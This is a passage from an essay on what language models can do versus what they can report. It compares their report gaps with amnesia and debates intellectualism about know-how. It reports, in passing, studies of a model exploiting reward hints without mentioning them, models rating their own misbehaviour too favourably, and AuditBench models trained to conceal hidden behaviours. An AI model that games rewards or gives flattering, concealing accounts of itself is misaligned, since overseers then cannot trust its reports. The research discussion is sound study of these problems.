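Some of the strongest policies have no language. A chess engine can beat any human player but cannot explain its moves, whereas a language model trained on a great deal of writing about chess plays badly. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected the two to measure how much information is lost when the engine's assessment is put into words.

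The researchers used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, and the language model Qwen3. One version received only text, typically a list of the engine's preferred moves with a probability and an estimated value for each. The other received the same text plus 32 signals derived from the engine's internal state. A small network learned to translate that state into a form the language model could process alongside words. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

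| Task | Language model alone | With the engine's text | With text and internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move (% correct) | 34 | 45 | 53 |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting players found them (correlation) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Writing commentary on a game (score from an AI judge) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

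Harini and colleagues call the shortfall in the text-only version "verbalization debt". The text helped somewhat in predicting moves, where a list of good moves is already close to the answer, but it barely helped in judging which puzzles people find interesting. A larger language model did not make up for the shortfall. On puzzle interest, a 4-billion-parameter model with the internal signals reached 0.38, while a 14-billion-parameter model with only the text reached 0.08.

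Two controls suggest that the improvement came from the engine's knowledge. When the researchers filled the 32 slots with signals from a program that encodes only the pieces' positions, the score for puzzle interest stayed at 0.08. Shuffling the engine's signals also removed most of the benefit.

Harini and colleagues conclude that text cannot faithfully convey what the engine represents. Their results support a weaker claim, because they tested a fixed summary of a few moves and values. A longer text that covered every legal move might have closed some of the gap. Their commentary results also count against the stronger claim. Skilled players preferred the comments from the version with internal signals in 72% of 180 judgements, and its advantage was larger for strategic insight than for accuracy. A system with language could therefore put at least some of what the summary left out into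 words once it had access to it.

The study does not show a policy misdescribing itself, because people designed the summary and the engine reported nothing. It is closer to the work on introspection adapters, where information that guided behaviour also became available for description only after researchers added a trained component to pass it on. The result seems to hold for Go as well. In a smaller experiment with the Go engine KataGo, the internal signals improved predictions of human moves by about ten percentage points over text alone.

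### Correct reports and wrong moves

In the cases so far, behaviour is reliable but the description is missing or wrong. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, where a model has the right information but does not act on it. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in a small maze shown as text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 of its moves.

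They estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes on its internal state to read its location, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. In separate runs, they asked it direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to preferences. This assigns a value *g* to each state of the maze, and assumes that the model is more likely to make a move if it leads to a state of higher value:

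> probability of move *a* ∝ exp(*g*(state after *a*))

The method then searches for the values that make the model's actual moves most likely. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, given the estimated beliefs, between the best move and the move the model made.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probes indicate an 80% chance that the model represents its location as cell P and a 20% chance that it represents it as cell Q.

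| Move | Value if in P | Value if in Q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. An agent that knew which cell it was in would go up from P and right from Q, for an expected value of 4.8. The difference between 4.8 and 4.2 is due to uncertainty about the cell and does not count towards the gap.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the maze, since the probes identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

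The size of the gap is hard to trust because the estimated values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. On states set aside for testing, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent failure to act on beliefs may therefore come from errors in the estimated values.

When asked directly, the model correctly reported in three cases that a wall blocked one direction, and still moved that way. The researchers also made it choose a move and answer six questions about its situation at repeated points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct.

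The model also settled on a move long before it wrote the choice down. Its preference typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated the chosen move, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens (several hundred words) earlier.

Written reasoning can strongly influence what a model does even when it records a decision the model has already made. When the researchers combined the maze from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model mostly favoured the move that the reasoning had originally accompanied. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed its preference if it had been less than 70% sure, and did so 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure.

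The collisions with walls are the most direct examples of a correct report alongside a wrong action, but there are only three. The researchers also asked about the walls in separate runs, so the answers may draw on information that played no part in the original moves.

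## Are the gaps in models the same kind of evidence as amnesia?

A gap between doing and saying is informative only if we know why the words are missing. Amnesia became important evidence because the studies of it, taken together, came close to meeting five conditions:

1. **Separable systems.** Researchers had evidence that remembering and doing depend on different parts of the brain, because they knew roughly which tissue each group of patients had lost.
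2. **Intact performance.** Patients could not remember practising but still learned normally, like the 28 who did the rotary pursuit task.
3. **An opposite case.** People with Parkinson's disease remembered the training in the weather-prediction task but failed to learn the task itself.
4. **Comparable tests.** The opposite case made it unlikely that the memory test was simply the harder one.
5. **No motive to misreport.** H.M. had nothing to gain by saying that he had never traced the star before.

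The human studies suggest that the procedural and declarative systems are not fully separate. For example, amnesic patients failed at a habit task when feedback came a few seconds late. The model experiments provide much weaker evidence of separate systems than the human studies do, as five of the gaps described so far show.

| Gap in a model | Separable systems | Intact performance | Opposite case | Comparable tests | No motive to misreport |
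|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences after 1,000 training steps | Partly: choices and reports relied most on different layers | Yes: choices matched the intended preferences well | None known | Unclear: a choice takes one letter and a report takes five numbers | Yes: training never rewarded or punished a report |
| Recipes without five banned ingredients | Untested | Yes: about nine dishes in ten obeyed the ban | None known | No: a report needed words that training had suppressed | Yes: training never rewarded denial |
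| Exploiting hints for a reward | Untested | Yes: the model used the hint on over 99% of prompts | None known | No: nobody asked the model about the hint | Yes: training did not penalize mentioning it |
| Explaining how it added 36 and 59 | Partly: researchers traced the addition, but not the explanation | Yes: the sum was right | None known | Unclear: describing a hidden computation is harder than adding | Yes, but school arithmetic supplied a ready answer |
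| Predicting how often it misbehaves | Untested | Unclear: the behaviour was not a skill to preserve | None known | Unclear: a rate covers hundreds of prompts | No: models rated themselves better than other AI agents |

None of these gaps meets every condition. The hidden preferences come closest, partly because they were random and belonged to fictional characters, so the model could not guess them from common sense and no answer made it look better than another.

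### What the missing report is about

H.M. could not recall his practice sessions, whereas the models misdescribed their preferences, their habits or their method of adding. The models' errors are closer to those of healthy people with normal memories, such as the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice of stockings and ball players who wrongly believe that they watch the ball continuously.

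This difference makes the models more relevant to the dispute about know-how in one respect. The fact that H.M. forgot the sessions is only indirect evidence about whether he knew that a certain way of moving the pencil worked. A model's failure to say how it chooses is closer to the kind of fact that matters to intellectualists.

### One network for acting and reporting

On Squire's account, a healthy person who practises mirror drawing forms two kinds of memory in different parts of the brain, and an injury can destroy one of them. A language model uses the same weights to make choices and to report on them. As far as anyone knows, it has no separate store of facts it can state, so nothing in it corresponds to what the surgeon removed from H.M.

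On Squire's account, people normally have separate mechanisms for doing and remembering. In the models Atkinson and colleagues tested, separate mechanisms for choosing and reporting accompanied inaccurate reports, which suggests a deeper contrast between people and these models.

The gaps also have different histories. H.M. lost an ability he had had for 27 years. The model had never been able to report these preferences, and it gained that ability by practising only the choices, whereas practising mirror drawing never gave H.M. a memory of his earlier sessions.

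Some smaller models ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices. A missing memory would not explain that pattern, because someone who has merely lost information should do no worse than guess.

### Trained answers and general beliefs

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves. Atkinson and colleagues begin their paper with examples of models claiming to be unbiased or not to know sensitive facts. The models in AuditBench have concerning hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. People also lie about themselves, but nobody adjusted H.M.'s brain to make particular answers more likely.

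A model may describe itself too favorably even if it was never trained to deny anything, as happened in *Strangers to Themselves*. In that paper, questions about AI agents in general worked at least as well as questions about the model itself, so a large part of what looks like self-description may be a general belief about AI.

H.M. usually found the task unfamiliar, but a model that lacks the relevant information often gives a definite answer anyway, so researchers have trouble telling whether the information is absent or hidden by a stock answer.

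These problems are much more likely to affect reports about bias, cheating or deception than reports about things developers are unlikely to have trained a model to hide, such as how much Gregor Samsa likes noisy washing machines.

### Removing layers as a kind of lesion

The comparison with amnesia works better for the research methods. Neurologists learn what a brain region does by finding out which abilities people lose when it is damaged. Atkinson and colleagues did something similar when they switched off layers of a model's adapter.

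Removing part of an adapter has advantages that brain surgery does not. It undoes only the recent training in that layer and leaves the original network intact. Researchers can also put the part back, then remove a different part from an identical copy.

Removing layers showed where a model kept the information. It did not eliminate the model's reports while leaving its choices intact, so it did not show that damage can separate choosing from reporting.

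Their experiment on the 14B model comes closer to a dissociation. With only its early layers trained, the model apparently chose no better than with all of them trained, but it reported its preferences much more accurately. A difference in how strongly it had learned the preferences could not explain the more accurate reports.

Comparing models in which different layers were trained is still more like comparing two people who were taught the same thing in different ways than comparing an injured person with a healthy one.

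### Instructions at every session

H.M. had to be told what the star task was each time he came back, and a model that chooses hotels for Prometheus likewise needs a prompt for every choice. By Stanley and Krakauer's reasoning about H.M., the model therefore has no lasting skill at choosing hotels. But the prompt is the same before and after training, so it cannot explain why only the trained model follows Prometheus's odd tastes. Repeated instructions cannot explain why H.M. improved from day to day either. Stanley and Krakauer could accept this and still insist that neither H.M. nor the model would start without instructions.

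The two cases differ in how much the instructions contain. The hotel prompt lists the five features that matter, including noise and room size, so the model doesn't have to discover them. H.M. apparently had to work out for himself how to move a pencil that he could see only in a mirror.

### Models that state a strategy and do not follow it

The opposite case would be a model that can say what to do but cannot do it. Singh (2026) looked for this in *Scaffolding the Strategist* by testing language models on Harold Hotelling's classic economic model, in which competing firms choose where to locate and what to charge. In one version, two cafés compete for tourists who dislike walking. Three of the questions required the language models to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. Another language model judged whether each answer identified the right principle and applied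 it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 of 27 answers and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified it in 10 and applied it correctly in 5.

Singh reports that the gap closed for GPT-5-mini when the prompt told it to state its principles, make predictions and only then decide. It then got the principle right in 7 of 27 answers and the result right in 7 of 27, but the paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers. The table probably counts 4 answers with the right principle and the wrong result, which were offset in the totals by 4 others with the right result but not the right principle. If so, the average gap disappeared even though individual answers were still mismatched.

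These results do not provide the missing opposite case. Naming a principle is easier than calculating with it, so a model with limited ability would do worse on the calculation even if both tasks relied on a single ability. The models also did not act in a market, but gave both the principle and its application in a written answer. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for the methods of expert investors, but it counts the order of an investor's checks as procedural knowledge, although someone could state that order as a fact. A counterpart to the Parkinson's patients would be a model that could report Samsa's trained preferences but did not choose according to them.

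### What intellectualists can claim

Intellectualists can say that knowing a fact doesn't require being able to state it. On this view, the model at 1,000 steps already knew what Samsa liked, because information about his tastes guided its choices between machines it had never seen. It only lacked a way to put that information into words.

Some opponents of intellectualism agree that having declarative knowledge does not require being able to report it. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington point out that neuroscientists routinely credit infants and animals with declarative knowledge, although neither can report it. They also mention people diagnosed as being in a vegetative state who could not show what they knew through ordinary behaviour but could communicate through mental activity.

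A theory of tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025) adapts from the philosopher Martin Davies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes the intellectualist's claim more precise. In this theory, tacitly knowing a rule requires more than behaving as if one followed it, but the rule need not be written down somewhere inside.

Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to many questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first has memorised each answer separately, while the second uses a single internal component for all of them. Only the second network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is, because changing that component would change all of its answers together, whereas a change to the first network would affect only one question.

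Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard. A network represents the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought no shared feature could cause both to go through the same process. Budding replies that language models represent similar inputs in similar ways, which is enough for them to process the inputs similarly.

Budding's evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located a fact in a model's weights and rewrote it. In one of her examples, the edited model's output places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and has people passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

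The model with hidden preferences may meet this standard too. If one internal representation of Samsa's taste for noise affects all his choices, the model has tacit knowledge of that taste before it can report it. The experiments make this plausible, but nobody has shown it by changing one preference and checking that all the relevant choices change.

The main objection is that tacit knowledge may not be knowledge of facts. Budding notes that critics deny that tacit knowledge consists of beliefs, because it usually operates only in particular circumstances, while a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that Samsa likes noise could use this to choose a present for him, warn his neighbours or answer a question about him. At 1,000 steps, the model's information seems to have affected little besides the choice between A and B. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge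 in a stronger sense.

According to intellectualism, knowing how to choose for Samsa means knowing a fact about a way of choosing for him. Even if the model knows that Samsa likes noise, that is a fact about his tastes, and not obviously one about a way of choosing. The model is therefore better evidence for the claim that people and machines can use information they cannot state than for the claim that know-how consists of such information.

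Animals raise a similar difficulty. In *Dumb like a fox?*, Robertson and Springle (2026) examine three intellectualist accounts of animal know-how and find all three inadequate. An intellectualist who says that a model knows facts it does not report has to explain why the same reasoning would not credit simple creatures with such knowledge too readily.

### What anti-intellectualists can claim

Anti-intellectualists can say that the same model had only a disposition to choose. On this reading, the information about Samsa, stored in late layers, only pushed the output towards one letter, and the model did the task well without having anything that counts as a fact.

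Piccinini and Hetherington give a reason to call this know-how, using a standard from Jerry Fodor, who compared the mind to a computer. A computer's processor is wired to do a few operations and does everything else by carrying out stored instructions. On Fodor's standard, a system that carries out instructions knows *that* those are the operations to perform, while a system whose wiring produces the operations directly simply knows *how* to perform them.

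Piccinini and Hetherington argue that brains are systems of the second type. Neuroscientists have found no processor in the brain that fetches instructions from a separate memory. A brain learns by changing the same circuits that do the computing. Fine-tuning similarly changes or adds weights that take part in the computation. It does not give the model a list of Samsa's preferences to consult. By this standard, the model knows how to choose for Samsa without knowing that he likes noise.

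But the standard would also count a model's reports as know-how, so it can't support a contrast between choices and reports. A model's weights also produce its answers to factual questions, so its ability to name a celebrity's parents would count as know-how, as would its accurate reports at 3,000 steps. The standard does not identify any propositional knowledge that the model lacked at 1,000 steps and later gained.

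Anti-intellectualists also have to explain why the model's reports later became accurate. They could say that the model first had a disposition and later learned a fact. Intellectualists could say that the model had the same information throughout and that training made this information available for reporting. The layer experiments fit both descriptions, because they show where the information was stored but not whether to call it a disposition or knowledge of a fact.

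The model gave fairly accurate reports after writing out its reasoning, but these may not support the intellectualists. If it worked them out from imagined choices, as Krakauer might find his cash-machine number by seeing which keys he presses, it was discovering a disposition. Its accuracy would then not be evidence that it already knew the fact.

### Reporting as another kind of know-how

Piccinini and Hetherington reverse the intellectualist view and hold that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how. To know that a cat is on the mat, on their account, a person must know how to do four things, and must have exercised this know-how:

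- represent that the cat is on the mat;
- base this representation on the fact that it is there;
- use the representation to guide action when needed;
- store traces of it.

Someone who sees a cat doesn't need language to have a detailed internal model of the scene, including the cat's shape and position and what it may do next. To tell a friend where the cat is, she has to pick out one aspect of that model and put it into a sentence. Piccinini and Hetherington treat this as a further ability, which people acquire along with language.

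On this view, the model at 1,000 steps could choose for Samsa but had not yet learned to report his preferences. This explains why further training and introspection adapters can improve a model's reports without teaching it new preferences, and why a model can report some things well and others badly, as with any skill.

Their definition of explicit knowledge fits the results particularly well. They call a representation explicit if its owner can put it into words with relatively little computation, and implicit if doing so takes a lot of computation or is impossible. The model that reported accurately only after writing out its reasoning therefore had implicit knowledge. By 3,000 steps, it could report the preferences immediately, so they had become explicit. The difference between implicit and explicit is a matter of degree, which suits a gap that training can gradually close.

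This account is weak because it could describe almost any result. On this account, a model that chooses well but reports badly lacks one kind of know-how, and a model that does the reverse lacks the other. The gaps are therefore compatible with the account but do not test it.

Piccinini and Hetherington recognise a related problem. Intellectualists can redescribe any know-how as knowledge of a fact about how to do something, anti-intellectualists can redescribe knowledge of that fact as knowing how to represent it, and the two sides could go on like this forever. Piccinini and Hetherington think only an account of the mechanisms can end the regress, and they base theirs on the brain.

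Extending the account to language models raises the question of where their representations get their meaning. Brains build models of their surroundings through perception and feedback from action, while a language model learns mostly from text. Piccinini and Hetherington cite some evidence that networks trained only on language also build internal models of the things they represent. But a network may need such internal models for only some tasks.

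### Do language models have knowledge at all?

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a language model might have. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Worldly knowledge depends on an internal model that preserves the structure of real things, such as how solid objects move and balance.

In their example, they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it always correctly chose the ball on the box. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube" and asked ten more times, it gave the wrong answer eight times. A person who pictures the objects would hardly notice the change of words. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the example illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about current models.

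Language models can acquire something closer to worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul describe a small model trained only on the move sequences of randomly generated Othello games. Researchers could read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. Yildirim and Paul caution that the model needed more than a million examples to learn a small, closed world.

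A model could choose Samsa's washing machine with instrumental knowledge alone. It has to turn ten numbers into one letter, which it can do without representing a noisy machine or a man who likes noise. If it has only instrumental knowledge, it knows nothing about Samsa beyond a pattern of choices, so its poor report is not a failure to express what it knows about him. That would favour anti-intellectualists. But Yildirim and Paul expect models to have worldly knowledge to varying degrees, so the same policy could involve more of it in one model than in another.

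This question remains open. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a dispute over whether models' performance comes from human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching. They trace it to deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

### Is a trained policy a skill or a habit?

Ryle thought a performance could be reliable without being skilled. In his view, a habit produces much the same performance each time, while a skilled person modifies each performance in light of earlier ones. Drill creates habits through repetition, and training develops the learner's own judgement through criticism and example.

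Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply this distinction to machines in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They argue that a chess program that follows fixed rules has neither habits nor skills. They compare its ability to play to the fragility of a vase, because it will keep losing to the same strategy without changing its play. A system trained by reinforcement learning, however, acquires its abilities through practice and feedback.

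They nevertheless call its abilities "blended", because they differ from human ones in several ways:

- People get rusty without practice, while a trained system keeps its ability.
- Developers can copy a trained system's ability to another machine at once.
- Tiredness and distraction make people unreliable, while a simple trained system can fail in conditions only slightly different from its training.
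- People adapt more flexibly to new situations, although advanced systems are narrowing the difference.

Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and text generators from 2019, so their doubts about flexibility apply less well to current language models. The point about upkeep still holds, but it has a drawback. Ryle said of a skilled person that "the agent is still learning". By that standard, a model with fixed weights is skilled only until the conversation ends, while H.M. kept improving from day to day.

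The distinction between skill and habit is a problem for anti-intellectualists who want to use models as evidence. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, following Ryle, hold that skilled people treat features of a situation as reasons and can explain what they are doing by giving those reasons. If that is part of skill, a policy that a model follows but cannot describe looks more like a habit. Intellectualists can then say that the policy is no counterexample, because their theory is about know-how, not habits. Stanley and Krakauer argue similarly that H.M. did not acquire a motor skill.

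Two objections weaken this reply. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) argues that Ryle confused two senses of the phrase "acting automatically". People may say that someone acted automatically to explain how she succeeded without paying attention, or to explain why she made a mistake. An experienced typist acts automatically in the first sense, and someone who drives to her old address after moving house does so in the second. Hertzberg thinks that Ryle's sharp contrast between skill and habit disappears once we separate the two senses.

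*Troubles with intellectualism* similarly argues that fluent people talk, read and play the guitar without standing back to judge each step, but still show skill and understanding. If so, a skill does not become a habit just because the person performs it without a running commentary.

Hertzberg's distinction suggests that it is better to ask whether a trained policy responds to new reasons than whether the model can describe it. If the prompt said that Samsa now shared his flat with a newborn baby, a model that still chose the loudest washing machine would be automatic in the sense that explains mistakes. A model that switched to a quiet machine would be responding to a reason, even if it still could not report how much Samsa had liked noise. We cannot distinguish these models by their choices in the hidden-preference experiments, because a rigid habit and a flexible skill would both match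 the trained preferences.
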